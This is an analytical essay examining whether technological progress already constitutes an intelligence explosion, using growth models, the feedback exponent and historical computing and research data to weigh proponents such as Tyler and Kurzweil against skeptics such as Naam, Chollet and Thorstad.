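# Whether technological progress is already an intelligence explosion: what growth data shows about self-improving systems

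## What an intelligence explosion is and how growth data could show one

In an intelligence explosion, systems that design better systems raise capability at an ever faster rate. The idea dates from the early decades of computing, and it has become a practical matter because AI companies now use their own models to help build more capable ones. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, whether AI does a small part of the work or all of it.

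Much of the argument about where this leads draws on other systems that improve themselves. A chip maker designs its next chips on computers that contain its own chips. An economy spends part of its output on research that raises later output. Long growth records exist for such systems, but writers draw opposite lessons from them. Interpreting the records requires a clear idea of what would count as an explosion, and a little algebra.

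### What Good's argument requires

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. It defines this as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man ...". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than its makers could, and that machine could design a better one again. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

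The argument for an intelligence explosion depends only on the machine's ability to design better machines. A machine that beat everyone at law and poetry would not start an explosion if it designed computers no better than its makers did, but a machine good only at designing its successors might. Good's earlier version of the argument, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), required only a machine "good enough" to put to work on designing a better one.

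Good's argument doesn't specify how fast machines would improve or where improvement would stop. It also lacks a premise about how much better each successor is, which it needs to get an explosion. If each machine designs a better one but each improvement is half the size of the one before, the improvements continue forever, yet their total never exceeds twice the first. The philosopher David Chalmers later supplied such a premise, the "proportionality thesis", on which a given increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made the central problem of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) how much a mind gains by working to make minds better. He also noted that many people had by then questioned Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably"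 follow.

Economists have since raised the same objection. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that even full automation of AI research need not produce an explosion, because improvements may get harder to find or some slow step may hold up the rest. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and use "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as people and training compute. Growth data can test only the looser sense of an explosion, in which progress speeds up as capability rises, because no data series can contain an infinite value.

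### Why a feedback loop is not enough

A system has a feedback loop when its output later becomes its input. Most technologies arguably have one, as Cunningham and colleagues remark, and AI has long had several. Finding a loop therefore does little to show whether an intelligence explosion is under way.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first self-sustaining man-made nuclear chain reaction, at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. A neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and those split more atoms. This loop was present throughout the experiment, but the multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced, rose as Enrico Fermi's team drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile. They first moved the rod in six-inch steps. At each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off, because the factor was still below 1 and each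 round of fission was smaller than the last. Then they drew the rod out another twelve inches. The factor reached 1.0006, and the count doubled every two minutes until they stopped the reaction 28 minutes later.

Yudkowsky offers the pile as a simple case, not as an analogy for AI. After the pile went critical, its reaction grew very fast but steadily, with the doubling time staying at two minutes. An explosion in Good's sense requires doubling times to get shorter, so growth data would have to show this as well as fast growth.

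*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) separates absolute growth from relative growth, which people often confuse because any exponential curve looks as though it is accelerating. A quantity that goes from 1 to 2 to 3 grows at a constant absolute rate. One that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 grows at a constant relative rate, even though its second step is larger. Exponential growth has a constant relative rate, and it can be slow. Thorstad calculates that at 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold.

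### The feedback exponent

The usual way to write the difference down is

dA/dt = kA^p

where A is the level of whatever is improving, dA/dt is how much it gains per unit of time, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The feedback exponent p measures how strongly the level already reached feeds into further gains. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p−1). When p is below 1, that rate falls as A rises. When p equals 1, it stays put and growth is exponential. When p is above 1, it climbs.

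In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) works out the growth curve for different values of the exponent p (he calls it r, but r has another use below). The curve is a straight line when p is 0 and quadratic when p is one half. Growth is hyperbolic when p is above 1, which means each doubling takes less time than the last, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

Under the equation, the time needed to go from A to 2A is proportional to A^(1−p), so each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones take the following times.

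| Months needed for | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 12.0 | 12 | 12.0 |
| 2nd doubling | 17.0 | 12 | 8.5 |
| 3rd doubling | 24.0 | 12 | 6.0 |
| 4th doubling | 33.9 | 12 | 4.2 |
| 5th doubling | 48.0 | 12 | 3.0 |
| First ten together | 898 | 120 | 39.7 |

Systems with p at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 are indistinguishable for the first year. With p at 0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before, and a thousandfold gain (ten doublings) takes about 75 years. With p at 1, the same gain takes ten years. With p at 1.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, so the same gain takes 40 months, and the formula reaches infinity after about 41 months.

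Published models of an explosion can be steeper still. Thorstad cites one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in the first 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level at 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at 18 months.

Ord doubts that any researcher in the field expects growth to become literally infinite, and treats the infinity as a sign that something missing from the model must take over before the predicted date. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that in finite systems, friction and limits usually slow growth long before then, bending the curve into an S. World population is the standard cautionary example. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model predicted that it would reach infinity by 2026. The 2019 United Nations projections that Thorstad cites show it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. A hyperbola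 can still describe growth well for a while. If AI capability followed one for a few years and then levelled off a thousand times higher, people who had planned for steady growth would still be unprepared.

### Reading p off a record

In principle, the exponent p is easy to estimate by dividing the length of one doubling by the length of the doubling before it. A ratio below 1 means p is above 1. If one doubling took 20 months and the next took 16, the ratio is 0.8 and p is about 1.3. If the second had taken 22 months, p would be about 0.86. A six-month difference in one measurement therefore separates a curve that reaches infinity in finite time from one whose doublings keep getting longer, and measures of technological progress are rarely that exact.

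More data is of limited help, because the power law is itself an assumption. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a measure that grows 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Under dA/dt = kA^p, rising growth rates always mean a hyperbola. But if the rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the measure would outgrow every exponential and still be finite at every date. Whether a curve reaches infinity depends on its whole future course, so no finite stretch of it can confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about its form. Ord counts a local exponent above 1 as evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as evidence against, but limited evidence either way. That seems right, and it applies to every data series in this debate.

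*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on recursive self-improvement, points out that a larger gain in one generation of AI systems does not necessarily make the next generation arrive sooner. A smooth equation cannot separate the size of each gain from the time between generations.

### Research effort and ideas that get harder to find

A bigger problem than noise is that growth in the equation dA/dt = kA^p depends only on the level already reached, while in practice people also keep adding researchers and money. A technology can double every two years for decades because each advance helps produce the next, or because its makers keep hiring more researchers.

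Economists separate the two with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In words, the pace of progress depends on how much research people do and on how much they have already found. More research brings faster progress, but twice as many researchers bring less than twice the pace, because some of them duplicate one another's work. And each further percentage gain costs more than the last, because the easy ideas went first. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives an example from AI: developers made models better by removing duplicated text from their training data, and nobody can make that discovery twice. In symbols,

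dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here L is research effort, which economists usually measure as the number of researchers or as spending divided by a researcher's wage, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. At λ = 1 no work is duplicated, and at λ = 0.5 doubling the pace takes four times the research effort. The exponent β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

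If research effort is fixed, this reduces to the simpler equation, with p equal to 1 − β. Any positive β then puts p below 1, and percentage growth slows. To keep it from slowing, research effort L must grow by a factor of 2^(β/λ) each time A doubles. The inverse of that exponent, r = λ/β, is the returns to research. It is the number of times a technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, provided that effort grows at a steady percentage rate. At r = 0.5, research effort must grow by a factor of 4 each time the technology doubles, and at r = 2 by a factor of only 1.41.

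A century of steady exponential progress looks like p = 1, but it could also come from a loop with p well below 1 and a research workforce that never stopped growing. Jones explained modern growth this way, arguing that better technology supports more people, who then find more ideas. On his account, the loop is stronger if it includes researchers as something technology produces. If they are treated as outside the loop, it can't sustain progress without them. If the technology did the research itself, the test would be whether r is above 1.

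### Bottlenecks

The research equation treats all effort as interchangeable, but in most work one kind of effort can't fully replace another. A bottleneck is an input that limits total output however fast the other inputs grow. Suppose a programmer spends half of each job writing code and the other half waiting for tests to run. If the writing becomes ten times faster, the job takes 55% of the old time, so output rises to about 1.8 times its old level. If the writing becomes a hundred times faster, output rises to 1.98 times its old level. Even instant writing would only double output, because the tests would take as long as before. If nine-tenths of a job could be sped up without limit, output would rise at most tenfold.

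Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the slow steps weak links. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to choose which matrix to invert. Jones argues that economic growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of these links. How many remain in AI research is an empirical question, and the number changes as models improve.

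Bottlenecks also produce temporary acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one component of a system and the whole speeds up for a time. As that component improves, further gains in it matter less to the total, and progress stalls unless AI starts to improve the slow component too. Some components also have low ceilings. Code that already runs a chip at 50% of its possible efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Someone who measured p in the middle of a spurt would get a number above 1 and could wrongly conclude that the acceleration would last.

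### The choice of unit

All of this assumes that A is a definite quantity, but many technologies can be measured by more than one quantity. If a chip's transistor count goes from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000 to 8,000 at equal intervals, its growth is exponential and p is 1. The base-2 logarithm of the same counts rises by exactly one at each interval, so by that measure growth is linear and p is 0.

The choice of scale matters in practice, because people use both. Ord discusses chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen in a roughly straight line. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other, so the programs' strength has grown exponentially. Some writers have taken the straight line to show that chess saw a slower kind of progress than other fields, but neither scale is obviously the natural one.

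Switching to a logarithm can turn a curve that speeds up into one that does not, but it cannot remove a true infinity, because if A grows without bound by some date, so does its logarithm. Other changes of unit can remove an infinity. Suppose a system's accuracy rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9%. Accuracy has gained nine percentage points and then 0.9, while the average number of tasks between failures has grown tenfold twice, from 10 to 100 to 1,000. If the system ever became perfect, the number of tasks between failures would go to infinity, but accuracy would stop at 100%.

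The returns to research have the same weakness. Whenever the number of transistors along one edge of a chip doubles, the number on the whole surface doubles twice, so r is twice as high if we count the surface. A value of r means something only in relation to a unit, and the unit has to suit the question. Similarly, saying that a technology is "accelerating" means little without a unit. Tadepalli addresses this by measuring AI progress as the amount of research labour AI supplies, so that the input is research and the output is capacity for research.

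### Three readings of the record

Writers who accept this algebra still disagree about what past growth shows. Some hold that the explosion has already begun, because people have always used their best tools to build better ones, progress has sped up enormously over human history, and AI is the latest turn of the same loop. Skeptics reply that companies, research fields and economies that improve themselves have mostly slowed in percentage terms as they grew. Thorstad gives the usual reason, that good ideas become harder to find, and sees no sign that AI will be an exception. Yudkowsky sets out an argument that past growth is a poor guide to a loop in which the researcher improves too, because gains in farming, science and computing compounded but nobody could use them to build a larger or faster human brain. The dispute depends on whether p was above 1 in any past loop after allowing for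 growth in outside inputs, whether r is high enough for each gain to produce the next, and whether either number would stay the same once people were no longer doing the research.

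## The view that the explosion has already begun

Good expected the explosion to begin when someone built a machine that designs machines better than people do. An opposing view holds that it has already begun, since people and their tools have been improving one another for a very long time and AI that helps build AI continues the same process.

### Tyler's argument

The programmer Tim Tyler, in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, starts from Good's definition, which he thinks picks out the wrong thing. Good tied the explosion to an ultraintelligent machine. But the process he described needs only an intelligent system that can modify its own algorithm, and that system need not be a single machine or outdo people at everything. Tyler's candidate is "the man-machine symbiosis", meaning people together with their computers and the networks that connect them. Nobody could design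 a modern processor without computers, so each generation of chips helps produce the next. (Ramez Naam, a skeptic, draws the opposite lesson from the same loop at Intel.)

His programming examples are modest, and he wrote before machines were expert programmers. When he started out, he wrote machine code for a computer with 32 kilobytes of memory and spent much of his time making programs fit. Compilers, which translate readable languages into machine code, later took over most of that drudgery. Other tools reclaim unused memory, test programs and find errors. Refactoring tools rearrange code without changing what it does, a job once given to junior programmers.

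Tyler expects machines to keep taking over tasks in this way, one domain at a time. Machines' strengths differ so much from ours that a machine of "roughly human" ability overall would be far better than people at some things and far worse at others. Machines would therefore take over design gradually, and the explosion would have no sharp start.

Tyler also answers the objection that no explosion can have begun because the individual people who design today's machines are not getting more intelligent. He calls this a fallacy, because the real designers are networks of people equipped with machines, and both the networks and the machines keep getting better. This shows that the design side is improving, but not how much the unimproved part, the human brain, slows down everything else.

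### A process older than people

Tyler traces the explosion back to the first brains, which let animals simulate an action before performing it. He thinks it sped up when animals began to use intelligence in choosing mates, and again with culture, tools and the internet. He quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that the largest nervous systems have doubled in size about every 15 million years since the Cambrian explosion 550 million years ago. The processing power of robot controllers, by contrast, doubles every year or two.

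Moravec's figures give about 37 doublings at a constant pace (p = 1), followed by a switch to a medium where doublings come roughly ten million times faster. Such an abrupt speedup fits poorly with a process that has no sharp starts. Brain size is also weak evidence of a feedback loop, since competition between predators and prey could make brains grow even if bigger brains did nothing to produce still bigger ones. Mate choice would provide that feedback, but Tyler gives no measurement of its strength.

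### Kurzweil's claim about rates

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argues that technology's percentage growth rate itself rises exponentially, a pattern he calls double exponential growth. He attributes this to two feedbacks. Each stage of a technology supplies better methods for creating the next, and people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective.

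His main series covers 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers and measures how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. That number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He added series for computer memory, communication speeds, internet hosts, DNA sequencing, device size, and American output and productivity. He agreed that individual technologies level off, but argued that another then takes over. Integrated circuits were the fifth technology to drive the computing trend, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He also expected the economy's growth rate to double about every decade. At that pace, growth would have risen from 3.5% a year, which he gave as the official "speed limit" for the American economy, to about 14% by 2020,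 several times the actual rate.

Kurzweil's own algebra gives a surprising answer about where the acceleration comes from. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the stock of knowledge about building computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to V. This gives dW/dt = cW, which is ordinary exponential growth. To make the rate rise, he brings in N, the money spent on computation, which grows exponentially on its own:

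dW/dt = cN(t)W

The percentage growth rate is now cN(t), so it rises in proportion to spending. In this model, all the acceleration comes from growth in spending, and using better computers to design computers contributes only steady exponential growth. Kurzweil says that cheaper computing attracts the extra money, which would make spending part of the feedback loop, but his equations don't include that link.

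### The version held by AI company leaders

The recent version of this view is about AI. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, declared in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that "the takeoff has started". He conceded that researchers using AI to build better AI is not the same as a system rewriting its own code unaided, and called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". As evidence he mentioned scientists who say AI has made them two or three times more productive. That figure measures the scientists' output, not how fast AI improves. He also described other feedback loops, in which AI earns money that pays for more data centres, and robots may one day build more robots and chip factories.

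By July 2026 Sam Altman's wording was stronger. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him telling a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk wrote much the same. *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred to say that we stand in the "foothills", and that Anthropic said its Claude models could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. People still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

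In Tyler's view, the explosion began hundreds of millions of years ago and includes every tool, so it would be under way even if nobody had invented AI. Altman describes a recent explosion that depends on one technology that can do research on itself. Tyler expects no jump in speed, whereas Altman raises the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year or even a month, which is 10 to 120 times the present pace. Altman also describes progress as exponential and as "one smooth curve". Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, which a tenfold speedup would break, so he may be using the word loosely. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) describes AI builders whose views are even further from Tyler's, because they fear that progress will soon accelerate violently.

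Critics of the company leaders mostly dispute the word "singularity". An article from the University of Sydney (2026) takes the term to require machines that exceed human intelligence and repeatedly improve themselves, and finds that the systems Altman sells do neither. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, objects that intelligence has many dimensions and that progress is fast on some and slow on others, so he doubts there will be a single magic moment. Tyler starts from almost the same premise but concludes that the explosion needs no such moment and is already under way.

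### Two meanings of "explosion"

Much of this disagreement is about what "explosion" means. In a spoken synopsis of his essay, Tyler defines an explosion as exponential growth due to a chain reaction, as in a nuclear bomb. By this definition, any self-reinforcing growth at a steady percentage rate counts as an explosion, including the growth of a savings account with compound interest. It is hard to deny that an intelligence explosion in this sense is happening, because people use computers to make better computers.

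Little follows from meeting the definition. A loop that doubles capability every 35 years and one that doubles it every month both satisfy it, and so does the reaction in Fermi's pile. The definition also excludes little in practice. If almost any new AI ability can count as a further sign that the transformation has arrived, as Quiroz-Gutierrez remarks of Altman's version, it is hard to say what would count against the claim.

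"Explosion" can also mean growth whose percentage rate rises (p above 1). This is the meaning that matters for anyone wondering whether the next decade will resemble the last. Tyler switches between the two meanings. His definition requires only exponential growth, but in the same synopsis he predicts that an "existing accelerating trend" will continue, a claim that needs supporting data.

### What the price of computing shows

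The computing data up to about 2000 favour acceleration. In *ROBOT*, Moravec (1998) found that the speed of calculation rose a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold from 1940 to 1980, so the doubling time fell from about four years to two. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) ran a stricter test on six series covering data storage, data transmission and computation, five of which reach back to the nineteenth century. They kept only the record-setting performances, and in all six series they could reject constant exponential growth in favour of growth with shrinking doubling times.

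They could not tell which faster curve was right, because three fitted about equally well: a hyperbola, Kurzweil's double exponential, and two plain exponentials with a break between them. The last of these is a problem for Tyler and Kurzweil, because a one-off change, such as the arrival of electronic computers in the 1940s, could have caused a single break without any rising feedback before or after it.

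Even taken at face value, the acceleration was slight. Under the formula in Kurzweil's 2001 essay, which was fitted to the twentieth-century data, each doubling between 1930 and 2000 took about 2% less time than the one before. This puts p at about 1.03, without adjusting for growth in research spending.

The same formula also gives doubling times for the years after he wrote, so we can check the law against data he had not seen.

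| Period | Reported doubling time (years) | Kurzweil's 2001 formula, mid-period (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1910–1950 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 1950–1966 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Around 2000 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 2005–2023 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 2023–2025 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil put the doubling time at about sixteen months and calculated that a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. His earlier formula implies a gain of about 220,000 times by 2023, though that figure is not his own. He now describes the long-run trend as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which means growth at a constant percentage rate. This is a weaker claim than the one he made in 2001.

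The figure for 2023–2025 comes from the research group Epoch AI, which measured the performance of AI chips per dollar spent and gives a range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Kurzweil tracks the best machine available, while Epoch AI tracks the average purchase, so the rise from 1.3 to 1.7 years may only reflect that difference. But another Epoch AI analysis, of graphics processors, found a longer doubling time of 2.46 years. None of these estimates is close to 0.9 years.

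Kurzweil's curve still has defenders. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, an online post from 2023, argues that short periods show only one technology levelling off, and that the next technology could return computing to the curve. It projects that computing will be roughly a thousand times cheaper by 2030, compared with ten times at recent rates. By Epoch AI's measure, price-performance improved 2.5-fold from early 2023 to the end of 2025, so meeting the projection would take a further gain of about 400-fold over the rest of the decade. A former chip designer replied to the post that successive hundredfold gains had taken six, nine and eleven years. Those intervals put p at about 0.91 and then 0.96. The best-known data series behind the accelerating version of the view has stopped accelerating, though a new computing technology may reverse this.

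### The prediction of no jump

Tyler predicts that progress probably will not suddenly speed up once "sluggish humans" leave the loop, because machines will already be writing most of the code and progress will already be rapid. He expects people to keep reviewing the machines' work for a while, but less often as their confidence grows. This prediction is the best reply to the charge that his thesis is true by definition, because anyone who expects an explosion to start when people leave the loop must expect a visible change at that point.

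Tyler's forecast does not follow from gradual handover alone. Suppose a machine writes an improvement in one minute and a person takes 24 hours to review it. If people review every improvement, each takes 1,441 minutes. The average falls to 145 minutes if they review one in ten, about 15 if they review one in a hundred, and one if they review none. Total speed rises more than a thousandfold, and most of the gain comes after machines have taken over all the writing. Thinning out the reviews over fifty years would produce a long, smooth acceleration, but doing it over six months would look like a jump. The forecast therefore depends on how slowly people hand over the last tasks and how much faster the machines are by then.

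Tyler rules out a sudden break, but he does not predict steady growth either. In *How long before superintelligence?*, he expects machines of human-level ability to accelerate the development of their successors. If that acceleration lasted long enough, it would be an explosion even in the sense that requires p above 1.

To check the forecast, researchers would need to track both the share of AI research steps that still require a person and the pace of AI progress over the same years. A sharp rise in pace as that share nears zero would refute Tyler's forecast. A smooth record would be harder to interpret, because AI that improved slowly and steadily without an explosion would also produce one.

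## The view that self-improving systems slow down as they grow

Tyler counts the chip industry, where computers help people design better computers, as part of an intelligence explosion already under way. Skeptics point out that this loop has run for decades and has produced steady growth at best. They expect AI that builds AI to slow down as it grows, as other self-improving systems have.

### Naam's argument from companies

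The software engineer and novelist Ramez Naam made this case in a 2010 essay, which the philosopher Magnus Vinding quotes at length in *When Machines Improve Machines*. In Naam's view, greater-than-human intelligences already exist in the form of groups of people who work together through computers, draw on software and huge stores of recorded knowledge, and do things no unaided person can. Intel is such a group, and it improves itself because its faster chips let its engineers run more detailed simulations and leave more of the design work to software. If self-improvement by a superhuman intelligence were enough to cause an intelligence explosion, Intel should already have had one.

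Naam observed that Google's growth slowed. Its revenue, workforce and number of servers were still rising, but by smaller percentages over time, and the same was true of Intel and most other large technology companies. He attributes this to negative feedback, in which growth creates conditions that limit further growth. For example, a company may run out of new customers or need ever more managers to coordinate its staff.

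Revenue and headcount are poor measures of intelligence, though. A company's sales can level off because everyone already owns its product, even while its engineers get better at their jobs. Naam's *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an updated version of a 2014 blog post, gives a more relevant measure. Intel's loop helped drive Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, and Naam writes that the doubling time seems to have stayed "roughly constant". That is exponential growth (p = 1), so the product kept up its percentage growth rate while the company's fell. Neither record has the shrinking doubling times that an explosion requires. Thorstad also cites an economic review which found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so chip makers kept up the pace only by putting far more outside labour and capital into research.

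### How hard each better mind is to build

Naam's 2014 post adds a theoretical argument. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that minds beyond the human level would create still better ones in less and less time. Naam replies that this depends on how much harder it is to design a better mind. Suppose the work grows with the square of the intelligence, so that a mind twice as intelligent takes four times the work. Naam calculates that an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor would manage only a 19% gain, and the gains would keep shrinking, so no successor would be more than twice as intelligent as the first AI.

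His figures follow if every generation gets the same amount of time and starts from scratch. The human team has an intelligence of 1 and builds an AI of intelligence 2, which takes 4 units of work. The AI works twice as fast as the team, so it does 8 units in the same time, enough to build a successor of intelligence √8, or 2.83. Later generations approach 4 but never exceed it, because an AI of intelligence 4 would do 16 units of work in that time, exactly what it takes to build its equal.

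Designers rarely start from a blank page, however. If each AI keeps its predecessor's design and does only the extra work, the ceiling disappears.

| | Intelligence, starting afresh | Intelligence, building on the last design |
|---|---|---|
| First AI | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Second AI | 2.83 | 3.46 |
| Third AI | 3.36 | 5.08 |
| Fourth AI | 3.67 | 6.80 |
| Limit | 4.00 | none |

Growth in the right-hand column is close to linear, so p is about 0. More generally, if a mind of intelligence N takes N^m units of work to build, p is 2 − m. Percentage growth speeds up only when m is below 1, meaning that a mind twice as intelligent takes less than twice the work. Naam's conclusion that there is no takeoff unless difficulty scales linearly, or very nearly so, still holds after the correction. It slightly understates what takeoff requires, since linear difficulty gives only steady exponential growth.

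The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, disputes the model's assumptions. The original 2014 post assumed that the AI's successor would be only 70% as intelligent as the AI itself, and Gwern points out that an AI could do better by copying itself. The model also holds computing power fixed, although an intelligent AI might acquire more.

Nobody knows m for the design of minds. Naam borrows the square from computational chemistry, where even the fastest approximate methods scale that way. Problems in that field stayed hard although a dollar bought trillions of times more computing than in the 1950s. In Dvorsky and Naam's debate *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, he also cites "NP-hard" problems, for which every known exact method takes explosively more time as the problem grows. Gwern answers that useful work seldom needs an exact solution to the worst case. Finding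 the shortest route through a large set of cities is NP-hard, yet researchers have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. Gwern's reply weakens the analogy but doesn't give a better value of m.

### From one company to the whole economy

If an AI needs more computing power to keep improving, somebody has to make the chips and generate the electricity. Vinding bases his own argument on this dependence. He argues that people have always used all their existing tools, old and new, to build the next ones. Engineers in almost every field already rely on computer programs for calculations that no person could do, so superhuman abilities have long helped to produce further ones. This has led to continued growth without an abrupt explosion.

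Human software engineers are one component of this system, and Vinding questions whether they are the main thing holding it back. Even if they were, and a million times as many workers suddenly joined them, progress would soon run into limits on hardware production and energy. Removing those limits means improving mines, factories and power stations, and everything they depend on. Even Intel is a small part of the world economy and can't function without the rest of it. Vinding concludes that asking whether intelligence can explode amounts to asking whether the economy can. He accepts that the economy's growth rate has risen sharply in the past, but thinks recent trends in economic and hardware growth give reason to doubt that it will again.

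Vinding's argument shows that a loop confined to software must eventually stop, but not how soon. If better software could make existing computers a thousand times more productive, AI could improve a great deal before anyone had to build another power station. Forethought's *Will AI R and D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* examines such a loop, in which AI systems that can do all of AI research develop better systems, which then do the same. To rule out large gains from this loop, he would need to estimate how much improvement present hardware allows.

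Testing may slow self-improvement sooner than hardware does. The novelist William Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, imagines an AI that runs on 10,000 computers and has 1,000 ideas for improving itself to test. If each idea takes 12 hours to train and check, and there are no spare computers, one round of improvement takes 1.4 years. With ten times the hardware, it would take about seven weeks, so the time per round depends on the available computing power.

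Hertling agrees with Naam that AI won't leap past people in days or weeks, but he still expects an upheaval because software can run in many places at once. He assumes that computing power doubles every 18 months. An AI that first needed 10,000 computers would need about 100 a decade later and one a decade after that. The best AI might improve slowly while the number of AIs grew very fast. If the copies did research, total research effort would grow just as fast, and slow improvement in each AI would no longer imply slow progress overall. Computing has become cheaper more slowly than Hertling assumed, which would lengthen his timetable but not change the point about copying.

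### Science with ever more scientists

The AI researcher François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, applies the argument to research. Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, argues that science has advanced at a roughly steady pace while its resources grew rapidly. The number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900, then grew roughly tenfold in 50 years in the twentieth century. Discoveries also gave later researchers better tools. But he judges that physics advanced no further between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before, and that computer science had only a few times more knowledge when he wrote than in 1960, even though its machines were a million times faster.

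These are one scientist's impressions, and "understanding" has no agreed unit. Chollet supports them with a simulation in which a new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random required effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time with 100 points of effort each, and choose the remaining discoveries that give them the most impact. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher gains 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

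Chollet calls this an exponential decline, but his numbers don't fit one. The second researcher achieves 61% less than the first, while the third achieves only 21% less than the second. The third would have achieved about 120 points if the rate of decline had stayed at 61%.

The difference matters because he then models a self-improving AI by assuming exponential decline. Each discovery makes the AI faster, but is worth only a fixed fraction of the one before. The AI's total knowledge therefore approaches a ceiling, its speed stops rising, and its progress falls towards zero. If the nth discovery were instead worth 1/n of the first, progress would still slow, but the total would have no ceiling. Chollet accepts that progress could be exponential at the start if enough big discoveries remain. He also considers new paradigms, which open up more discoveries, but assumes that those get harder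 to find in the same way.

In a 2017 essay he extended the claim to self-improving systems in general, arguing that they cannot achieve exponential progress in practice. He added that intelligence is part of a wider system and can't grow by itself like a "brain in jar". The claim about exponential progress is too strong, because chips improved exponentially for decades. The chip record fits well with a weaker claim, that self-improving systems don't sustain exponential progress unless the resources they get from outside keep growing.

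### Faster computers and slower gains

Thorstad argues that defenders of an intelligence explosion have taken on a heavy burden of proof and not met it, though he doesn't try to prove an explosion impossible. They need very fast growth to last until machines are as far ahead of people as people are of mice, and a short burst of acceleration is no evidence that it will. Chalmers, for instance, defended his proportionality thesis by arguing that Alan Turing's ability to design things was only a fairly small step above an average person's, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer.

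Thorstad explains why ideas get harder to find by comparing research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. AI researchers might fish faster, but he argues that they can't escape the problem, because easy fish become scarce no matter who is fishing.

That is a good reason to expect β to stay above 0 even when AI does the research. But research effort would then rise along with AI's ability. If the two rise in proportion, p equals 1 + λ − β, and growth speeds up whenever λ is larger than β, that is, whenever returns to research are above 1. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, ideas get steadily harder to find, but p is still 1.3. So the drag that Thorstad's pond describes rules out an explosion only if it is large enough.

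He also doubts that better hardware makes machines proportionally more intelligent. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of five tasks: chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and modelling underground oil reservoirs. In each, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. If intelligence behaves like this, even exponential growth in intelligence would need hardware to improve faster than exponentially.

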